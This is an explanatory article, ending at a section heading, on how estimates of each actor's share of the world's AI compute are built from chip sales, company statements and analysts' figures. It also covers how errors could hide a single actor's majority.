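# Errors in Estimates of AI Compute Shares and the Risk of an Unnoticed Majority

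## What is a compute share, and why would it matter if a majority went unnoticed?

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips made for AI work, excluding ordinary servers. Developers need it to train AI models and to run them for users. These chips are called accelerators, and the main families are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. An actor's compute share is its AI compute divided by the world total. The actor may be a company, a group of companies or a state.

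Some people who think about AI and political power treat half of the world's AI compute as a danger threshold, above which a single actor would command more than everyone else combined. No government or treaty has adopted this threshold. No official body counts the world's AI chips either, so researchers estimate each actor's share from chip sales, company statements, satellite images and electricity use. These estimates contain errors, and if they understate an actor's share by enough, a majority could go unnoticed.

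### Calculating a share

Accelerators differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor guide to computing power. Most of the figures below therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit named after Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion comes from *AI Chip Owners*, an open data set from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. 8-bit arithmetic is a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. For chips that cannot do it, the conversion uses their 16-bit speed instead.

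Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e. A company that owned a million TPUv7s and no other chips would therefore have had a compute share of 2.3 ÷ 20, or 11.5%.

The choice of unit can change a share substantially. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on Epoch AI's data, puts China at about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips. H100e measures a chip's rated speed, but memory and software also affect what the chip delivers. Epoch AI calls the conversion approximate, and most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is less accurate for inference, the running of trained models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November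 2026 estimate that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An owner whose chips are mostly new could therefore hold more of the world's inference capacity than its H100e share suggests.

### Owned, used or located

A share also depends on what puts a chip on an actor's account: owning it, using it, or having it on one's soil.

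Google is the largest owner of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google rents a good part of that capacity to outside customers.

OpenAI is close to the reverse case. It owns very little hardware, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The 90% interval, the range the estimators think has a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's share by ownership is near zero, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts its share by use between 10% and 15%. That percentage depends on the denominator, which here is the chips then running, perhaps 12 to 16 million H100e. The same 1.74 million is under 9%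 of the 20 million sold.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Chips are often in a different country from their owners. American companies build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent capacity offshore.

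Which measure to use depends on the risk being considered. If the concern is a company trying to out-develop its rivals, use is probably a better guide than ownership, because a tenant decides what the chips compute until its contract ends, although the owner can then decline to renew. Location is a rough guide to how much compute a state could take over at short notice, since a government can regulate or seize chips on its territory whoever owns them.

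### Why half?

The worry rests on the idea that compute gives its holders power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power within a country have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, and that capable enough AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials instead. An actor's compute limits how many AI systems it can run at once and how fast it can develop better ones.

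The further argument for one half as the threshold is a rough one that comes more from informal discussion than from any founding text. As long as every actor has less than half of the compute, the others could in principle pool their chips and match the leader, but no coalition can match an actor that has more than half. The lead may also grow if better AI brings in revenue that buys more compute. Something similar is already visible on a smaller scale, as Epoch AI expects fast-growing revenue to let Anthropic and OpenAI take a larger share of the world's compute.

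Critics can fairly call the 50% threshold arbitrary. Nothing physical changes at that point, rivals rarely pool their chips, and an actor with 35% of compute facing dozens of small competitors may be more dangerous than one with 51% facing a single rival with 49%. Some would rather track the leader's margin over the next-largest actor.

The objection seems right, but the majority threshold still has some use as a warning, provided somebody notices when it is crossed. Other actors can respond only slowly. A competition authority can block a merger, a government can change its export rules, and allies can build data centres together, but each of these takes months at best and more often years. If the leader's advantage compounds in the meantime, a majority that others discover a year late may be much harder to counter than one they saw coming. A false report of a majority could also do harm,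 by pushing rivals into a race they would otherwise have avoided.

### The shares at the latest count

Most AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five American ones (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The remaining quarter or so belonged to others, including neoclouds (smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips) and the AI developer xAI.

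These figures are medians, and the total they are based on has been revised. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026; by May the estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Some revisions corrected errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until 15 April the ownership data had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which made the world total about 1 million H100e, or 5%, too high. An inflated total makes the share of every correctly counted owner look smaller than it is. A 5% error has a slight effect, making a true share of 25% appear as about 24%.

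No single company owns close to a majority of AI compute. Google would have to double its share to reach one. The five hyperscalers together own well over half, and well over half is located in the United States. 何 puts the American share of newly acquired compute at 78% for the first half of 2026. Neither of these majorities has gone unnoticed. But the hyperscalers compete with one another, and the US government does not run their data centres, so neither majority is controlled by a single decision-maker.

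A merger, a long lease or nationalisation could bring compute that is already included in estimates under one actor's control. No chips would have to move, so a tally of chip sales would show nothing unusual.

Use of compute is shifting faster than ownership. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that their joint share starts at 20% and that their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. On the same assumptions, it would pass 50% after a little more than three years. The two companies are rivals, so this would not be one actor's majority either, but it shows how quickly a modest difference in growth rates can turn a minority share into a majority.

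### Three ways to miss a crossing

**The data arrive late.** Epoch AI published its owner shares for the end of 2025 in April 2026, and a few months is a long time in this market. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as the analyst Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports. Google's whole stock of TPUs came to almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped another 2 million. (Not all of those need have gone to Google, since Anthropic planned to buy TPUs of its own in 2026.)

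A delay in the data does more harm when an owner is already close to a majority. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose it triples again, from 20 million to 60 million H100e. An owner that begins the year with a quarter of the stock, or 5 million, needs 30 million to hold half, so it has to acquire 25 million of the 40 million new H100e, about 63%. That would be hard to do quietly. An owner that begins at 40% needs only 55% of the new H100e, and a table one year out of date would still show it at 40%, well below half.

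Timing can also mislead in the other direction. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the vendor books the sale, which may be when they reach a server assembler. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips run in a data centre, so an estimate could show a majority a quarter or two before the chips that make it up are all running.

**The chips are hidden.** In this case, public estimates credit existing compute to another owner or leave it out of the world total. Smuggling is the best-studied example. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the top of that range is only 8% of the world total, far too little to raise China's share from 5% to half. Epoch AI notes that the estimate covers chips and servers that physically entered China, so it excludes the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese customers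 rent, mostly legally. A government's secret data centres would also be hidden compute, but there is less public evidence about them.

Waiting for better data helps when a chip sale is reported late, because the sale eventually appears in somebody's accounts. It may not help when a chip passed through a shell company, because the sale is already recorded under the wrong name.

**The range of the estimate includes one half.** Here nobody has concealed anything and the figures may be up to date, but they are too imprecise to show whether an actor has a majority. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the median. An actor with an estimated 8 million H100e out of a world total of 20 million has an estimated share of 40%. If it actually has 1.5 times the estimated amount and the figure for everyone else is right, it has 12 million out of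 24 million, which is exactly half.

An interval for a share will often be narrower than this, because some errors cancel. If the estimators overcount Nvidia's total sales, they overcount for all its customers together, so the customers' shares relative to one another barely change. Other errors do not cancel, such as a wrong guess about how many of those chips one buyer took. The intervals also depend partly on judgement. They come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input to see how much the results vary, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that the inputs involve some guesswork. If the guesses are too confident, the interval will be too narrow, and one that stops at 47% may not rule out a majority. Where an interval does extend past one half, the published range includes a possible majority, but a reader who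 notes only the median will miss it.

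## How are the world's AI chips counted from sales and company statements?

Chip companies report their revenue to investors but seldom say how many AI chips they ship, so most counts of the world's chips divide revenue by a price per chip. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, AMD and Google's TPUs. It takes its count of Amazon chips mainly from a statement by Amazon, its count of Huawei chips from outside analysts, and its count for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, largely from that company's annual report. The chips of these six designers make up the world total of about 20 million H100e, so a mistake in the count for one designer also changes the estimated shares of owners who bought none of its chips.

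### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the compute in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI is more confident in its count of Nvidia chips than in any other count, because Nvidia reports its AI hardware revenue separately and its executives often comment on which chips are selling.

The calculation begins with Nvidia's quarterly "Data Center" revenue, which the company divides into Compute and Networking (cables and switches). Epoch AI uses only the Compute part, which has been 80% to 85% of the total in recent years. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111 billion in the nine months after that. Some of this revenue comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it came from hardware.

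Epoch AI then splits this money among chip models. Nvidia does not consistently publish a breakdown, so Epoch AI pieces one together from remarks on earnings calls. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper, which includes the H100. That was about a third of data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Compute revenue. Where Nvidia has given no detail, Epoch AI simplifies by grouping the H200, an H100 with more memory, with the H100. It also sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade chip, to zero, which in effect adds the L40's revenue to the H100's.

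The next step is to estimate the price of each chip. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, so the evidence comes from press reports, analysts' estimates and occasional remarks by executives. Published figures for the H100 in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for that year and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, and its Compute revenue includes the other server parts. By one cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s cost about 38% more than the eight chips alone. But most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, so the average premium is probably much smaller. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this premium.

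Epoch AI divides revenue by price to get a number of chips, then converts that number to H100e. In its table for early 2025, sales of the B200, the first big-selling Blackwell chip, were about $19.3 billion at roughly $37,000 each, or 521,000 chips. Each B200 has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so these chips count as 1.3 million H100e. In the same quarter, Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s, a model it had slowed down to satisfy US export rules on China, and those count as only 54,000 H100e.

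The chip count depends heavily on the price per chip, which nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly. Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's Compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share of it, which gives about $126 billion of H100 and H200 revenue through October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. The extra 800,000 H100e would be 4% of the world total.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which at that price would mean about 5 million chips. Huang may have rounded heavily, sales of L40s and server parts may account for some of the gap, or Epoch AI may have credited Hopper with revenue from other chips. Epoch AI leans towards a price above $25,000, because a company that had sold 5 million chips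 would be unlikely to round the number down to 4 million.

So the price assumptions depend partly on the chip count they are used to calculate. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a programming error that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than it intended. Fixing the error raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions a little, and the total hardly changed. This is a sensible way to use a disclosure, but the model's agreement with Huang on Hopper chips is therefore not independent evidence that the model is right.

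An error in the estimated price of Nvidia's chips hardly changes its customers' compute relative to one another, but it does change Google's share, because most of Google's compute is TPUs. Suppose Nvidia's chips make up 12 million of the world's 20 million H100e, and the true number is 20% higher. The world total becomes 22.4 million. Google, with about 4 million H100e of TPUs and 1 million of Nvidia chips, rises only to about 5.2 million, so its share falls from 25% to 23%.

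### Google: somebody else's revenue

Google kept its TPUs for its own data centres until 2026, so it has no chip revenue to divide. It buys them from Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and hires TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. Epoch AI therefore estimates what Google paid Broadcom instead.

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. This includes networking chips, but its executives have said that custom accelerators account for 65% to 70% of the total, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the main customer besides Google, spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year. This figure is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so the companies had to disclose their dealings. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI starts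 from $20 billion, takes 65% of it for accelerators, and assumes that Google accounted for about 90% of the resulting $13 billion. That gives roughly $12 billion, in line with analysts' estimates of $11 billion to $13 billion.

There is no market price for a TPU either. Epoch AI builds one up from the cost of the processor silicon, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside it, the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as power delivery and testing. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

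price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. If Broadcom's margin is 50%, Google pays $10,000 for each one, and $12 billion would buy 1.2 million. If the margin is 65%, Google pays about $14,300, and the same amount would buy only 840,000. There is little evidence about the margin. Tan said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn about the same margin as the rest of the company, which was then around 75%. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%. Epoch AI uses a range of 50% to 65%, which gives a median price of $12,000 for a TPUv7. Outside estimates of the price are $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000.

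Even if the spending and prices are right, an estimate of Google's computing power could still be badly wrong, because TPU models differ so much in computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the TPUv5e, a small chip from 2023, which amount to 74,000 H100e. The same sum buys about 244,000 of its successor, the v6e, which amount to 226,000 H100e. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the month in which the factories switched from one to the other. Google does not publish that date, and Epoch AI relies mostly on conversations with experts, who say that production tends to move quickly from one model to the next.

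In January 2026 Epoch AI followed such advice and assumed faster switches, along with slightly lower margins for Broadcom. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, and its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

The main uncertainties in the Nvidia count are the price and how revenue is divided between chip models. For Google, Epoch AI also has to guess how much of the revenue came from Google, and the TPU price it uses depends on estimates of manufacturing cost and margin. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. If every other count is right, Google has roughly 22% of the world's AI compute at the lower limit and 27% at the upper limit.

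The subtraction is also getting harder because estimators have to separate Google's purchases from those of more customers. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta among Broadcom's growing shipments in 2026. The older figures may have a similar problem. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth Into 2026 and Beyond* names ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a likely third customer alongside Google and Meta. Epoch AI subtracts nothing for ByteDance in 2024, so any accelerators that ByteDance bought from Broadcom that year would be counted as Google's.

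Newer chip models add to the difficulty. You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, some 65% more than in the previous quarter, but that the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster.

### AMD and Amazon

The calculation for AMD's Instinct chips is the same as for Nvidia's, but the data are worse. AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre business, which also sells ordinary server processors. It has said that Instinct chips brought in more than $5 billion of the $12.6 billion total in 2024. AMD gave no such figure for most quarters of 2025. For the second quarter, for example, Epoch AI estimates that Instinct chips probably made up 25% to 40% of the $3.24 billion in revenue. Prices are also uncertain. An MI300X, AMD's rival to the H100, sold for somewhere between $10,000 and $15,000. These uncertainties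 matter little for the world total, because Epoch AI's estimates for AMD from January 2024 to September 2025 add up to only about 1 million H100e.

Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres and rents out their use, so again there is no revenue from chip sales to divide by a price. But Amazon said in its February 2026 results that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI adopted this figure in place of a much higher one it had inferred from Amazon's data centres. Each chip is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, so the total is about 940,000 H100e.

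A company statement still needs interpreting. "Landed" might mean delivered, or installed and running. The number also seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. These two uncertainties would shift the estimate in opposite directions, and Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%. There is also a lag between delivery and use. According to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026), Tan told analysts in September 2026 that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips but was unsure whether customers would deploy them on time.

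Amazon's statement also covers only one model. Estimates of how many older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips Amazon added in 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million. This fivefold range has a smaller effect on estimates of computing power because the chips are slow. Even a million of them would provide only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon-designed chips. Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025, but Epoch AI counted none in February 2026 because it had too little information to make an estimate. A year earlier, the bank Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025.

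### Huawei: 800,000 chips or 200,000?

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and combines the estimates of other analysts. They disagree, and so does the US government.

Most estimates put 2024 shipments of the Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI chip, at between 400,000 and 450,000. The Chinese news site 36Kr reported 400,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis and the broker Bernstein put the figure at 450,000. The *Financial Times* reported 200,000. Epoch AI estimates about 400,000, plus 50,000 of the newer 910C, for which SemiAnalysis was the only source.

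For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 910Cs, while Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that the bank Mizuho forecast 700,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because it published far more detail than the others. Epoch AI's own best estimate is about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, or 800,000 chips in total. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave a much lower figure, telling Congress in June 2025 that the number would be "at or below 200,000".

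Kessler and the analysts were probably counting different things. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025), Kessler meant Huawei's production capacity for the year. The analysts were estimating how many chips Huawei would ship, and Huawei had a stockpile of dies that it had obtained from TSMC through shell companies, in breach of US export controls. (A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. A 910B contains one and a 910C two.) SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the stockpile at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs over 2024 and 2025. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis believes Huawei used this stockpile to make chips in both years.

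The die counts support this explanation. The chips that SemiAnalysis attributes to Huawei for 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 2 million dies, fewer than TSMC had supplied. Huawei could therefore have shipped 800,000 Ascends in 2025 without any new dies from Chinese factories, and this would be compatible with an estimate that China itself could make 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have been counting only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the Commerce Secretary also cites an analysis by the firm TechInsights, which found that TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had made critical components of the 910C.

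But this explanation is an inference, because Kessler did not say in the reported testimony that the figure excluded chips with Taiwanese silicon. Not every high estimate depended on the stockpile, either. TechNode reported that SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, was already mass-producing the 910C, although only about 30% of the output was usable. If most of Mizuho's 700,000 chips were to come from SMIC, then Mizuho and the Commerce Department really disagreed. The explanation also doesn't account for the *Financial Times* figure for 2024.

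Loose use of the word "chip" adds to the errors. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* uses "chips" in its title to mean dies, and two million dies are enough for only one million 910Cs. Anyone who adds the two million to a count of finished chips will overstate that part of Huawei's compute by a factor of two.

A compute share should use the larger count of Huawei's chips, because a chip computes equally well wherever its silicon came from. Epoch AI converts its count of 800,000 Ascends to about 530,000 H100e. If Huawei had instead supplied 200,000 chips, all 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 H100e. The difference is under 2% of the world total, but the smaller count would cut Chinese companies' share from just over 5% to about 3.5%.

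According to a press report quoted in the House committee's letter, the White House later considered much higher estimates, of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, when it decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The committee doubted that China could make the chip at scale, or at all, without TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and sees the supply of HBM as the main limit.

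### Cambricon: a company that publishes its units

Unlike the other Chinese designers, Cambricon discloses its unit sales. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 units in 2025. That total includes small chips for devices outside data centres, which Epoch AI has to subtract. Epoch AI estimates that these small chips sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024. Cambricon earned 3.39 million yuan from them in 2025, which at that price is about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these leaves about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's AI accelerator.

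The adjustment for small chips involves guesswork, but it can cause only a small error. If Cambricon had sold no small chips at all, the number of accelerators would be only 6.5% higher. None of the price-based methods can limit the error nearly as tightly.

The chip's speed remains uncertain. Epoch AI takes an 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second from a press article and counts each Siyuan 590 as 0.26 H100e. Other reports give 345 trillion at 16 bits. If the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's 910C, each would count as about 0.35 H100e. Cambricon has the best unit data of the six designers but is by far the smallest, with 2025 sales of fewer than 40,000 H100e at either speed.

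### Chips outside the count

These totals omit several kinds of AI chip. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chip. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of that year, so it probably fell well short. The totals also omit chips from the start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue for 2025.

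Epoch AI believes that these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It bases this on fairly shallow research into each company, on estimates of the supply of HBM and advanced packaging, and on the reasonable assumption that people in the industry would be talking about any unlisted company that had reached AMD's size. If the true figure were 10%, the world would have about 22 million H100e instead of 20 million, and an owner listed at 25% would really have 22.5%. If a single actor owned all the missing chips, it would need about 44% of the listed compute to hold half of the total. The missing fraction may be growing, now that Broadcom is shipping custom chips to OpenAI and Meta in quantity.

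Epoch AI leaves out consumer hardware. Gaming GPUs can run small AI models, but they are poorly suited to large AI workloads, and data-centre products have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years. The counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for most others, so they miss earlier sales, which makes the total too low. Epoch AI also never subtracts chips that have worn out, which makes the total too high. Neither error matters much while the stock is growing so quickly.

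### How the doubts become a 90% interval

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate its intervals for Nvidia, AMD and Google. To take a simplified version of the TPU estimate, suppose that Google had spent its whole 2025 budget on TPUv7s, with 90% intervals of $11 billion to $13 billion for the budget and $9,800 to $14,700 for the price per chip. The simulation picks a random budget and a random price, favouring values near the middle of each range, and divides the budget by the price to get a number of chips. It repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range that remains after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

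In this example, the median is about 1 million chips and the interval runs from roughly 800,000 to 1.24 million. The smallest budget with the highest price would give 750,000 chips, and the largest budget with the lowest price would give 1.33 million. Such combinations are possible but rare, so the interval is narrower than the range between these extremes.

Epoch AI also has to choose a probability distribution for its random draws. Since January 2026 it has drawn all its chip prices from log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. It found that this change made little difference to the results.

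The width of the interval depends on how much Epoch AI knows about each chip, as these examples from its January 2026 estimates show:

| Chip and quarter | Median | 90% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, third quarter of 2024 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPUv6e, first quarter of 2025 | 405,000 | 302,000–526,000 | 1.7 |
| AMD MI325X, first quarter of 2025 | 33,000 | 20,000–52,000 | 2.6 |
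| Google TPUv7, third quarter of 2025 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |

The TPUv7 was new in that quarter, and nobody outside Google and Broadcom knew how much of the production had moved to it.

The total over many quarters can have a smaller percentage uncertainty than any single quarter, but only if the errors are unrelated. If Epoch AI has misjudged how fast a production line switched models, it will overcount one TPU model and undercount another, so part of the error cancels. But an error in Broadcom's margin would probably skew every quarter in the same direction, so adding quarters would not reduce the percentage error.

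A simulation also varies only the inputs that the modeller lets vary. Epoch AI enters zero for both the L40 and Trainium3, so no draw includes either chip. Some of the input ranges are guesses. For the GB200, the version of the B200 that most customers buy, the evidence pointed to a price of $35,000 to $40,000, but Epoch AI used $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls a "somewhat unprincipled widening".

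Huawei is the clearest case of an interval that depends on judgement. Without revenue or prices, Epoch AI chose ranges for the number of chips directly, and it advises readers in a table note not to take them too literally. Its 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 output is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's forecast of 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs would come to about 390,000 H100e, which is below the lower limit, and the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would be far below it. The interval reflects how unsure Epoch AI is after deciding to trust SemiAnalysis, but it hardly allows for the chance that SemiAnalysis is wrong.

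## How are the counted chips assigned to owners and users?

The owners of several designers' chips are easy to identify. Until the end of 2025, Google and Amazon kept the AI chips they designed, and Huawei sells almost entirely to Chinese companies. The owners of Nvidia's chips are harder to identify because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute to many buyers and does not publish how much each one buys. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI explains how it divides those sales, starting from a few remarks by Nvidia about its largest customers.

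### Dividing Nvidia's sales

Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. The figure has stayed close to half, but the group of customers it covers has changed. In early and mid-2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50%. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over 50%, and its finance chief explained that these were its top five customers, so this figure includes Meta. The combined share of all five companies had probably fallen from around 60% to about 53%, a change that readers would miss if they treated the two figures as the same measure.

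Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split the total among companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. The research firm Omdia instead estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024, with 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI takes rounded averages of the two sets. It then divides them by 0.88, because data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and hyperscalers presumably bought few gaming cards. For example, Meta's averaged share of 9.5% of total revenue becomes 11% of data-centre revenue.

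These estimates describe 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025, so Epoch AI checks them against the companies' capital spending. The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending. That would be odd, because Meta's spending was growing mainly because of AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It estimated Oracle's share at 7% to 8%, since Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's and went mostly on computing equipment.

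| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Capital spending is only a rough check on a company's share of Nvidia purchases. When Epoch AI tried to estimate shares directly from capital spending, it got 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. The check is even rougher for Amazon and Google, because Amazon also builds warehouses and Google spends heavily on TPUs. Epoch AI thinks either company's 2025 share is unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 15%.

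Even so, errors of this size have a limited effect on compute shares. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so one percentage point of its sales is about 130,000 H100e, or two-thirds of one per cent of the world total. If Microsoft had taken 18% of those sales instead of 21%, its compute share would be about 2 points lower. That difference could change the ranking of the hyperscalers but is too small to hide a majority.

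Revenue shares also need a correction for bulk discounts, because large buyers get more chips for each dollar. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. Let h be the hyperscalers' share of the chips sold and d their discount. Hyperscalers pay (1 − d) times the full price, while the average price across all buyers is (1 − hd) times the full price. Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by the average price therefore gives too few chips, and the correction factor is:

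(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose the full price is $30,000, the discount is 10% and hyperscalers buy half of the chips. Hyperscalers then pay $27,000 per chip, and the average price is $28,500. At the average price, $1 billion would buy about 35,100 chips, but a hyperscaler gets about 37,000, or 1.056 times as many. With a 5% discount, the factor is 1.026. Microsoft, which accounts for 21% of revenue, therefore gets about 22% of the chips. Epoch AI applies these shares only to the chips that Nvidia sells outside China, since hyperscalers have no use for the slowed-down models Nvidia makes for the Chinese market.

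The evidence on who bought AMD's AI chips is thinner. Epoch AI relies on 2024 estimates that Meta and Microsoft bought most of them, and extends those estimates to 2025. This matters for Meta because AMD's chips make up about a fifth of its AI compute.

### CoreWeave and the unlisted quarter

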